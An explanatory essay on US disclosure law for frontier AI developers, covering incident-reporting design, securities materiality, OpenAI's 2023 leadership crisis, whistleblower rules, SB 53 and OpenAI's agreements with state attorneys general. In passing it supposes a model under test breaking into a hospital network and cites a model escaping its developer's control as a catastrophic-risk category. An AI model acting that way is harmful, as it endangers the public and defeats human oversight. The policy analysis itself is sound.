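# Mandatory disclosure of AI safety failures and leadership conflicts to investors and regulators

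## Who must be told, and when

In the United States, companies that build the most capable AI systems have disclosure duties under two largely unrelated bodies of law. Securities law, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces, governs what they must tell current and prospective investors. A newer and much less extensive set of AI statutes governs what they must tell public authorities. One of these statutes, California's SB 53, defines a "frontier developer" as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

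Whom a frontier developer must tell about a safety failure or a leadership conflict depends largely on whether the public can buy its shares and on what it has already said about itself. For example, it might discover that its staff skipped a safety check before releasing a model, though nobody was harmed, or its chief executive might own part of a company that supplies it with chips. If the developer is private and has said nothing about either subject, federal securities law may well not require it to tell anybody.

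### What a reporting duty consists of

Any disclosure rule must specify who reports and to whom. It must also define a reporting trigger, the fact or event that creates the duty to report, and a reporting clock, the time allowed between the trigger (or its discovery) and the report. Finally, it must state what the report contains, who may read it, and what penalty a company faces for not reporting.

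*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven dimensions along which incident reporting systems differ and uses them to classify systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. These dimensions overlap with the legal elements of a disclosure duty but don't match them one for one.

| Dimension in Wei and Heim | Options | Part of the duty it bears on |
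|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or accountability for harm | All of them, indirectly |
| Actors submitting and receiving reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Who reports, and to whom |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Trigger |
| Level of risk materialization | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm event | Trigger |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Penalty |
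| Anonymity of reporters | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidentiality |
| Post-reporting actions | Information sharing, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Confidentiality and penalty |

The table has no separate row for when a report is due or what it must contain, but in the conference version of the paper, Wei and Heim (2026) suggest a phased report for severe incidents. The company would send a short notice soon after discovering the incident and fill in the details once it has investigated. This is sensible because a company rarely understands an accident on the day it happens.

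The policy goal is probably the most important row, though it looks the vaguest. Systems that serve both learning and accountability are rare, because people who expect a fine don't volunteer their mistakes. US aviation separated the two by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run the Federal Aviation Administration's voluntary reporting system. NASA removes the reporters' identities, and with some exceptions the FAA can't use the reports for enforcement. The system has collected over two million reports since 1975. But when the railroad regulator copied the model, only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete hard and guard technical details, would behave more like airlines than like railroads. Some evidence also supports making reporting mandatory. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys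 general cut consumers' identity-theft complaints by 10.1% on average.

### Harm, near miss and process failure

Whether anyone has to report the skipped safety check depends on what triggers the duty to report. A rule can require a report after harm, such as a death or a large theft. It can require one after a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, such as a model under test breaking into a hospital's network before an engineer shuts it down. Or it can require one after a safety-process failure, in which a developer fails to follow its own safety procedures or to describe them truthfully, whether or not anyone is harmed. The skipped check is a process failure, so the third kind of rule would cover it, but the first two might not.

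Mandatory systems mostly require a report when harm has occurred, and usually only when it is severe. Outsiders can often see such harm and notice if the company doesn't report it, but this trigger produces few reports, and they come late. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow the same proportions. If they do, a regulator who hears only about serious harm will miss nearly everything that might have served as a warning.

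Reports of near misses fill that gap, but they lead to disagreement about what could have happened. Industries tend to collect these reports through voluntary systems, and there is broad agreement in the safety literature that companies and employees should not be punished for making them.

Process failures, such as skipped checks, fit awkwardly into the framework because its scale from hazard to harm measures how far a danger has progressed, not how the developer behaved. Wei and Heim mention procedural violations, outcomes and system behaviour as possible bases for a reporting threshold, but leave open which suits AI. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) goes further, proposing that developers report on their internal safeguards, including cases where procedures "were not effective or were not adopted". This trigger is attractive because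 it can be clear-cut whether staff ran a test. However, outsiders will rarely detect a violation unless an insider discloses it, and a developer can reduce what it has to report by writing down fewer procedures.

Whichever trigger lawmakers choose, companies can exploit loose wording to avoid disclosure. Kesari also looked at state laws that exempted breaches of encrypted data, and found that companies did not report thefts in which the thief had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

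### Why investors and regulators learn different things

Investors need to know what affects the value of their shares, while regulators need to know what endangers the public, so the same event can matter a great deal to one group and hardly at all to the other. A leadership conflict is a private interest that may affect decisions made for the company, such as a chief executive's stake in a chip supplier. Shareholders have good reason to worry that this stake will lead the company to overpay for chips. A safety regulator has much less reason to worry, unless the stake leads the company to buy worse equipment or rush a release. A skipped safety check, by contrast, usually matters more to the regulator than to shareholders.

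Kolt and colleagues would send details of training runs only to governments, and information about risks and safeguards to governments, other developers and independent experts. They don't list investors as recipients. Securities filings, by contrast, are public, and a listed company generally can't give important news to a few favoured investors first. A precise account of how a model got past its safeguards therefore belongs in a confidential report to an agency with competent staff, and it would be reckless to put it in a public filing.

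### Materiality

Most disclosure requirements and bans on misstatements in US securities law apply only to material information, meaning information likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision. This test is harder to apply to events that may never happen than to events that already have. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a maker of materials for the steel industry, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering. Shareholders who had sold their stock in the meantime sued. Basic argued that merger talks become material only once the parties agree on price and structure. The Court rejected that rule and declined to set any other fixed threshold. Instead, it endorsed weighing the probability that an event will occur against its magnitude, "in light of the totality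 of the company activity".

Here is how that might work for an AI accident, with invented numbers. A developer is worth $400 billion, and a serious accident would cost it $200 billion in damages, lost customers and withdrawn products. If every safety check is done, its engineers put the chance of such an accident over the next year at 0.1%, so the expected loss is 0.001 × $200 billion = $0.2 billion, or 0.05% of the company's value. If one check is skipped, they put the chance at 2%, and the expected loss rises to 0.02 × $200 billion = $4 billion, or 1% of the company's value.

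*Basic* sets no cut-off, so this is a judgement call. Shares can move by 1% on an ordinary day, and a company's lawyers could argue that an expected loss of 1% is therefore too small to disclose. But most investors would presumably want to know about a one-in-fifty chance of losing half their investment because of a lapse inside the company. Suppose the accident would also do $2 trillion of damage to other people. The expected harm to them is $40 billion, ten times the shareholders' expected loss. Shareholders can't lose more than the $400 billion their shares are worth, so a test based on their interests will understate the harm from the largest accidents.

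The 2% is the least reliable number in the calculation, and the company's own managers supply it. In *Speech by Commissioner Lee on Myths and Misconceptions about “Materiality”* (2021), Allison Herren Lee of the SEC pointed out that management makes the first judgement about materiality, and that its lawyers and auditors have an incentive to agree. Her example was Bank of America, which asked its shareholders to approve the purchase of Merrill Lynch in 2008 without telling them of billions in estimated losses at Merrill. Its lawyers had considered the losses and concluded that they were immaterial. The omission contributed to damages and penalties of nearly $2.5 billion. The problem is worse when a company skips a safety check, because the check was how managers would have estimated the probability, and without it they can go on believing that the figure is 0.1%.

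### When silence is lawful

US securities law contains no general duty to disclose all material information. Lee called the belief that it does the most prevalent myth in the field. A company must disclose a material fact if a specific rule requires it, or if something the company has said would be misleading without it. Lee gave political spending as an example. The SEC received over a million requests to make companies disclose it, but they still rarely do so in their filings because no rule requires it.

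In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court limited investors' ability to sue companies for failing to disclose information. Macquarie owned a business that stored a heavy fuel oil with about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations body adopted a 0.5% cap on sulfur in shipping fuel, to apply by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents, and its shares fell 41% when it announced in 2018 that customers were giving up storage space. An investor sued under the antifraud rule, SEC Rule 10b-5, which forbids false or misleading statements in the sale of securities by listed and private companies alike. The investor argued that a separate SEC rule, Item 303, had required Macquarie to report the cap as a known trend. The Court held unanimously that breaching such a duty does not by itself violate the relevant part of Rule 10b-5. That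 part covers lies and half-truths, which are true statements that leave out a critical qualification, but not a "pure omission", where the company has said nothing that the missing fact would correct.

A developer can therefore skip a safety check in silence without breaking this part of the rule if it has never described its checks, but not if it has told investors that it tests every model before release. The SEC (2022), for example, charged the aircraft maker Boeing with misleading investors after two crashes of its 737 MAX. In November 2018 Boeing had assured the public that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". By then, according to the SEC's order, the company had determined that a flight-control function posed an ongoing safety issue and had begun to redesign the software. Boeing paid $200 million to settle, and its former chief executive paid $1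 million. The SEC faulted them for a lack of reasonable care, so a company can face such charges even if it did not intend to deceive investors.

The line between silence and half-truth remains contested. In *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure*, Georgetown law professor Langevoort (2025) borrows an example from the *Macquarie* opinion, in which a seller of land tells a half-truth by mentioning two planned roads nearby but leaving out a third that might cut through the property. Langevoort argues that the company Macquarie did the same when it filled in a required section on known trends and left out the worst one. If courts accept this argument, a developer that lists misuse and cyberattacks among its known problems but omits the failure of its own testing would be exposed to liability, though not if they read *Macquarie* broadly. The SEC can still enforce its disclosure rules directly,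 but Langevoort notes that two of the three tiers of civil penalty require a showing of fraud.

### What changes when a company lists its shares

The main disclosure rule for a private company is the antifraud rule, though a company with more than $10 million in assets and enough shareholders can come under the reporting rules without listing. In *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), the SEC invoked the antifraud rule against the founder of Nate, a private start-up, who allegedly raised over $42 million by misleading investors about the company's use of AI. But a private company outside the reporting rules files no annual report, so outsiders have little to check its claims against. Demand for private companies' shares is growing anyway, according to The Star's *SEC settles charges over SpaceX, Klarna, pre-IPO share fraud* (2026). That article concerns an investment adviser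 accused of making false promises to clients, not the companies whose shares the clients wanted.

A company must file a registration statement (Form S-1) with the SEC before it sells shares to the public. Silence alone can then create liability, because Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers the omission of a fact that the rules require in the document, even if the omission made no statement misleading. After that, the company must file an annual report and three quarterly reports each year, and a Form 8-K within days of certain specified events. The periodic reports must cover material risks (Item 105) and known trends (Item 303). Senior executives personally certify these reports, which gives them a reason to build systems that bring bad news to their attention, and a committee of independent directors oversees the audit. Investors can also sue more easily. Under *Basic*, those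 who traded in a well-developed public market can invoke a presumption that they relied on the company's public statements, because the share price reflected them. Holders of private shares will find that presumption much harder to use.

Once the company is listed, it has little discretion over whether to disclose its deals with a chip supplier in which its chief executive has a stake. As Lee noted, the rules on related-party transactions set a fixed threshold for disclosure that applies whether or not the deal is material. These transactions are deals between a company and its executives, directors, large owners or their relatives, or deals in which one of them has an interest.

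There is no such line for the skipped check. It may belong among the risk factors, where Langevoort insists that a company can't describe something that has already happened as a mere possibility. By that standard, a company whose safety procedures failed last month shouldn't say only that they "may fail". The Supreme Court heard argument in a case against Facebook that raised this question, but dismissed it in 2024 without answering it. Unless the event is on the Form 8-K list, managers can also usually wait for the next periodic filing, which may be up to 90 days away. Langevoort says they wait because the problem might go away, their jobs may be at stake, and the announcement could itself drive customers off. A developer that skipped a check in April could run it in May, get a good result, and have nothing left that the rules clearly require it to disclose in its next quarterly report.

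## OpenAI's 2023 leadership crisis and the SEC

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because it no longer trusted what he told it. OpenAI was private, and most of its investors learned of the board's complaint from a blog post. The SEC sent the company a subpoena the following month. The inquiry was a rare test of whether securities law applies to a private AI developer whose directors can't get reliable information from management.

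### The dismissal and Altman's return

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it announced a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors, and the nonprofit's board kept control of it. The directors had to make sure the business served the mission of developing AI for humanity's benefit, which they could hardly do unless managers kept them informed.

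On November 16, 2023, directors Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist, signed a document ending Altman's employment. They announced publicly that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and gave no examples. They named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, then replaced her within days with an outsider.

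*Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) uses exhibits from a later trial to reconstruct the days after Altman's dismissal. Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI that year, offered to hire all of OpenAI's employees. More than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to accept. Murati signed first, although she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, and Sutskever signed too. The staff also had money at stake, because OpenAI was arranging a tender offer in which investors would buy shares from them. Altman returned five days after he was dismissed, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

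### What the former directors said he withheld

The directors explained themselves only later. Toner testified in 2026 that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, according to Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026). She had learned of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, who was also a director when ChatGPT was released, said the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" at not hearing about it beforehand. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she is not a neutral witness, but she and Toner agree on this point.

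Two of the complaints matter more for disclosure law, one about safety oversight and the other about a leadership conflict. In a podcast interview in May 2024, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. She also said he had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund, while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company.

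Altman testified at the 2026 trial that he never received any money from the fund, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026). He said he had been general partner temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and putting anyone else in the role would have had adverse tax consequences. He also said he recused himself from related-party transactions. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that he was enriching himself, but the directors complained that they hadn't known about the conflict, and a board can't judge whether a conflict is harmless without knowing it exists.

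Even the claim that Altman had no equity needs a qualification. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports that he confirmed in court he holds an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, the start-up incubator he used to run. The difference between "no direct stake" and "no financial interest" could matter under the law on half-truths.

### OpenAI's answer and the WilmerHale review

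After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 the company published a summary of the findings, but not a full report. WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors. It found that the board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It attributed the dismissal to a loss of trust rather than concerns about product safety, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances or its statements to investors. It also faulted the board for acting in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. OpenAI's new chairman, Bret Taylor, relied on these findings when Toner made her accusations public two months later.

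Some of the testimony supports the criticism of the board. Sutskever, who voted for the dismissal, called the process "rushed" and the board inexperienced. Murati described her complaints as "completely management related". She wanted Altman to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

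However, the summary did not say whether Altman had told the board the truth about the Startup Fund or the safety processes, which is what investors or regulators would most want to know. It can be literally correct that the dismissal didn't arise from a worry about product safety even if the directors dismissed him for misleading them about safety, among other things. Zilis complained on the witness stand that the firm had not told the public what really happened (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). No rule obliges a private company to release an internal investigation, so OpenAI was free to publish as little as it liked.

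### What sworn testimony settled about safety approvals

The fullest evidence on safety approvals comes from *Musk v. Altman*, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in 2026. Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, warned the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Witnesses therefore discussed safety reviews mostly as evidence about Altman's honesty and OpenAI's commitment to its mission.

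OpenAI had an internal panel, the Deployment Safety Board, that reviewed models before release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model didn't need to go before this panel. *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words* (Peters, 2026) reports that she checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure that the model went through the panel. When a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said no.

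On Murati's account, then, nobody skipped the review. But Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked David Schizer, a nonprofit expert and former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it needed none. Schizer said that a board can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. His role was to give opinions on facts that Molo still had to prove (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). If Murati was talking about GPT-4 Turbo, as seems likely, her testimony contradicts Molo's version.

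Sutskever's evidence does not independently confirm the accusation, because it came from Murati. He had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo, using a form of disappearing email, with a section called "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records his questioning in October 2025, shows that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati. He had not spoken to Kwon, did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the panel, and realized in hindsight that he hadn't known whether Altman wanted it to.

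Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's safety staff, testified that Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the panel had evaluated it. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* quotes her view that the model posed no huge risk but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* reports that McCauley connected the India launch to GPT-4 Turbo and to Altman's claim about the legal department. The two reports are hard to reconcile. Either somebody has merged two incidents, or the witnesses disagreed about which model Microsoft released.

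Altman's reported replies were more general. He told the jury he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the board. He called his dismissal an "incredible betrayal", according to Quartz (2026).

The jury did not resolve any of this. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that the jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and that Gonzalez Rogers, who had asked for their advice, adopted the finding. Musk said he would appeal.

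Murati, who had first-hand knowledge, swore that Altman misreported a legal opinion on a safety review, and Campbell swore that a partner released a model in India before its review was done. If Campbell is right, the India release was a safety-process failure without apparent harm. The episode with Murati would also have become a safety-process failure if she had taken Altman at his word. No US statute at the time required OpenAI to report either episode to a public authority. Even a completed review might not have meant much, since Toner said the review panel's methods had become only "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

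### From a misinformed board to a misled investor

The Wall Street Journal reported on February 28, 2024, that the SEC was investigating whether OpenAI's investors had been misled. According to ABI's summary of the report, *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled*, SEC officials in New York had subpoenaed OpenAI in December 2023, sought records from current and former officials and directors, and asked some senior officials to preserve internal documents. They were also examining Altman's internal communications. Some of the newspaper's sources called the inquiry a predictable response to the board's announcement. One said the SEC had not identified any specific statement by Altman as misleading.

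That last detail is important, because misleading a board is not in itself securities fraud. Directors can dismiss a chief executive who deceives them, and he may have breached his duties to the company, but the antifraud rule concerns the purchase and sale of securities. To bring a case under that rule, the SEC would have had to prove each of the following:

1. OpenAI or one of its executives made a statement to investors, for instance in a presentation, a contract or an answer to a buyer's question. After *Macquarie*, saying nothing at all would not be enough.
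2. The statement was false, or left out something that made it misleading. "Our board oversees the safety of our models" might qualify if managers were giving that board inaccurate information.
3. The misleading part was material.
4. The statement was connected with a purchase or sale of securities. Microsoft's investment in 2023 and the employee tender offer are obvious candidates.
5. Whoever made the statement knew that it was misleading or was reckless about it. If a finance officer passed on an assurance from Altman in good faith, the SEC would have to show what Altman himself knew and how he was responsible for the statement.

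The SEC can avoid the fifth requirement by alleging only negligence, as it did with Boeing. Unlike private plaintiffs, it also doesn't have to show that any investor relied on the statement or lost money. Private plaintiffs would struggle to show this. The tender offer valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion, and by the time of the trial its valuation was $852 billion, so anyone who bought in that offer has probably made a lot of money.

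Such a case might fail if the false statement wouldn't have mattered to investors. Suppose OpenAI had told buyers in the tender offer that every model passes its Deployment Safety Board before release. Campbell's testimony about India, if accurate, would make that false. But she also said that the model wasn't very risky, and a defence lawyer would ask why an investor should care about a missed review of a fairly safe product. The best reply is that investors were relying on the procedure for later, more dangerous models, and on managers to tell them if it broke down. A court might accept this, but it's a harder argument to make than one based on a crash.

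If OpenAI had told the same buyers that its chief executive had no financial interest in any of its affiliates, his ownership of the Startup Fund would have directly contradicted that statement. Materiality would still be arguable, because Altman says he made nothing from the fund, but a jury can understand an undisclosed conflict without knowing anything about AI. Securities law would therefore probably have been easier to apply to the leadership conflict than to the safety lapse. There is no public evidence that OpenAI made either statement.

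The directors' statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" gave the SEC a reason to investigate. It would have had much less reason if they had announced that he was leaving to pursue other interests. Even a listed company, which must report a chief executive's departure on Form 8-K within four business days, generally doesn't have to explain it. The inquiry therefore began with a voluntary disclosure by directors who then lost their seats, and regulators can't count on such disclosures.

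No outcome of the inquiry appears to be public. The SEC told PYMNTS that it doesn't comment on whether investigations exist. It often ends them without charges, and after nearly three years, it seems more likely to have closed this one quietly than to still be pursuing it. If so, outsiders can't tell whether the SEC found that nobody had misled investors, found a misleading statement but couldn't prove it was material, or lost interest.

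### The exit agreements

The SEC's other source of information was OpenAI's staff, but many had signed contracts that discouraged them from talking. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to promise never to criticize it. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which for some was most of their wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed by the provision and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. The company dropped the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit paperwork and released most former employees from them.

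On July 1, 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, about a formal complaint they had recently filed. The office of Senator Chuck Grassley gave a copy of the letter to AP. The letter relied mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which forbids anyone from impeding direct communication with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones.

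According to Whistleblower Network News, the letter alleged four violations. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC. Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, so they would have had to warn OpenAI before reporting it. They also had to keep the agreements themselves confidential and give up the whistleblower awards that Congress created, which are worth 10% to 30% of what the SEC collects in a case with more than $1 million in sanctions.

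The lawyers asked the SEC to make OpenAI stop using such agreements, tell current and former employees that the terms were void, and pay significant fines even if it had already corrected the terms. They also asked for enforcement against companies that had retaliated, and for awards for people who report illegal agreements. OpenAI responded that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms.

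The SEC has not publicly brought an enforcement action, though it would not have needed a novel legal theory to do so. In September 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements required departing employees to waive whistleblower awards. A fine of that size would mean little to OpenAI, but an order to notify former employees might have mattered more, since people who believe a contract still binds them will keep quiet even if it doesn't.

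### Why safety concerns fit badly

Rule 21F-17 protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities law violations. A researcher who believes that a model could help someone make a biological weapon has nothing to report under it unless the company has also misled investors. In 2023, an OpenAI employee who knew that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India before the safety review could not have turned that into a securities complaint without knowing what OpenAI was telling its investors about safety reviews. Safety staff rarely see investor documents, and the people with access to them rarely know which reviews took place.

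The SEC is also the wrong recipient for an urgent warning. It can investigate and impose penalties, but it has no authority to decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release. Its whistleblower awards depend on how much it collects, so it pays nothing for preventing a disaster that never affects an investor. A company can also comply fully with the rule by adding a sentence to its contracts that permits reports to the SEC, while still restricting what employees say to journalists, outside scientists or the public.

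Despite all this, the whistleblowers' lawyer, Stephen Kohn, said that the safest way to report AI safety concerns was an anonymous complaint to the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives. He may well have been right in 2024. The SEC's scheme covers private companies, allows anonymity and offers money, and AI employees had no comparable scheme of their own. But it is odd that somebody worried about a dangerous model gets the best protection by presenting it as a problem for shareholders.

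### SB 53 and the federal bill

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, partly solves this problem by making some safety failures illegal in themselves. Large frontier developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about those risks. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that, because these duties are law, California's older whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports a breach to a government agency with reasonable cause to believe that it happened. An employee who sees a developer skip a review that its framework requires can therefore be protected for reporting it even if no investor was deceived.

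If nobody has broken the law, SB 53 protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That could mean a few members of a safety team or everyone who works on information security, and LawAI expects that courts may have to decide. The statute doesn't protect outside evaluators or contractors, though developers often hire contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour.

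The law also limits what these employees may report. They need reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also cause the harm in one of a few listed ways, such as by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. A cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count, however large. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, can cover a danger of significant harm to one person. An employee would probably struggle to estimate in advance whether an unprecedented accident would kill or seriously injure 40 people or 60, and LawAI worries that the threshold will discourage people from coming forward.

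SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act on it. It does not explicitly protect going public, even when danger is imminent. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who reported a monthly update, and brief the board every quarter. A similar channel could have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023, when their information arrived as screenshots in a disappearing email. But the law doesn't specify who should run the channel, and employees will have good reason to avoid it if the executive they are complaining about is in charge of it.

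The maximum fine for violating the whistleblower provisions is $10,000, compared with $1 million for other violations of SB 53. A large frontier developer by definition has revenue above $500 million, so the fine is at most 0.002% of a year's revenue. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, because an employee who suffers retaliation can seek damages and an injunction.

These provisions probably wouldn't have covered the central complaints against Altman. If Murati's account is right, the model went through its review, so there may have been no breach of the framework to report. A false remark to a colleague about what the lawyers thought also falls far short of a danger to more than 50 people. The ownership of the Startup Fund is unrelated to catastrophic risk. An employee could have reported it under California's general statute only if they reasonably believed that it broke some other law.

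The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill Grassley introduced in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, would go further on safety. It would protect people who report security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths. Employees who suffer retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and go to federal court if the department didn't act. According to congress.wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the remedies include reinstatement and double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. The ban on waivers would deal with exit agreements more directly than Rule 21F-17 does, because it would not depend on a violation of securities law.

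The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that twenty-two groups have written to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee in support of the bill. The committee had not acted on it by June 2026. Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026) lists the bill's latest action as its referral to that committee on the day Grassley introduced it.

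## OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a new corporation. Because a charity controlled that arm, OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. They agreed not to object after OpenAI made commitments in return about who runs the company and who can stop it from releasing a model. But these commitments don't require OpenAI to tell either state when a safety procedure fails or when an executive has a conflict of interest.

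### Why two states had a say

A charity has no shareholders to object if its directors give away its assets, so state attorneys general can step in instead. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's charity law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

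OpenAI's first restructuring plan, in 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control over the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review that October, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also investigated. Goldman (2025) reported in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* that more than 30 experts, including nine former OpenAI employees, urged both to intervene. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

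The two officials had a strong bargaining position because OpenAI had to restructure by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank. Obsolete, a newsletter that obtained a letter from OpenAI's lawyers to Bonta, reported that SoftBank could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed.

Charity law also gave the attorneys general a reason to ask about safety. In September 2025, after news reports linked chatbots to suicides, they wrote to OpenAI's board that the plan was "subject to review". According to Mondaq's *Too Much Chatter?*, they argued that OpenAI had to avoid harming people before it could claim to benefit them. On this view, an unsafe product violates the charity's purpose even if investors lose no money.

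### What OpenAI agreed to

California signed a contract with OpenAI, and Delaware issued a Statement of No Objection with largely the same terms. The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must normally balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26% in the for-profit, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

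The table lists the safety and governance terms in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and shows which of them relate to safety-process failures or leadership conflicts.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Safety decisions | The corporation's directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues, not shareholders' finances or any other interest | Both |
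| Safety and Security Committee | It stays with the Foundation, reviews safety processes, and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds permit it | Safety-process failures |
| Committee chair | The chair stays off the corporation's board but may attend its meetings and receives the information its directors receive | Safety-process failures |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, serve only on the Foundation's board | Leadership conflicts |
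| Independent directors | They form a majority of the corporation's board, which itself decides who is independent | Leadership conflicts |
| Conflict policies | The company has "robust" policies, and only independent directors sit on its audit and risk, compensation, and nominating and governance committees | Leadership conflicts |
| Training | Directors who sit on both boards study their duties to each every year | Leadership conflicts |
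| Resources | The corporation gives the Foundation the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge | Neither directly |
| Mission | The corporation shares the Foundation's mission and publishes OpenAI's charter | Neither |
| Teenagers and others | OpenAI continues its measures to reduce risks to them | Neither |
| Public report | The corporation reports on its progress toward the mission at least once a year | Neither expressly |
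| Meetings | Senior executives are available to Bonta's office quarterly, and members of a Foundation committee twice a year | Neither expressly |
| Structural changes | The Foundation gives 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Foundation rights or a move out of California | Neither |
| The committee's powers | Bonta gets advance notice of material changes, and prompt copies of the contract behind its approval right | Neither |
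| Experts | Bonta can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review transactions that require notice | Neither |

OpenAI must therefore give notice before a planned change to its structure. Advance notice makes sense for a change of control, which a company schedules, but it couldn't work for an accident. The rule has some force within its narrow scope, since a notice that leaves out material facts doesn't count as filed. But the California agreement sets no fine for breaking it. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

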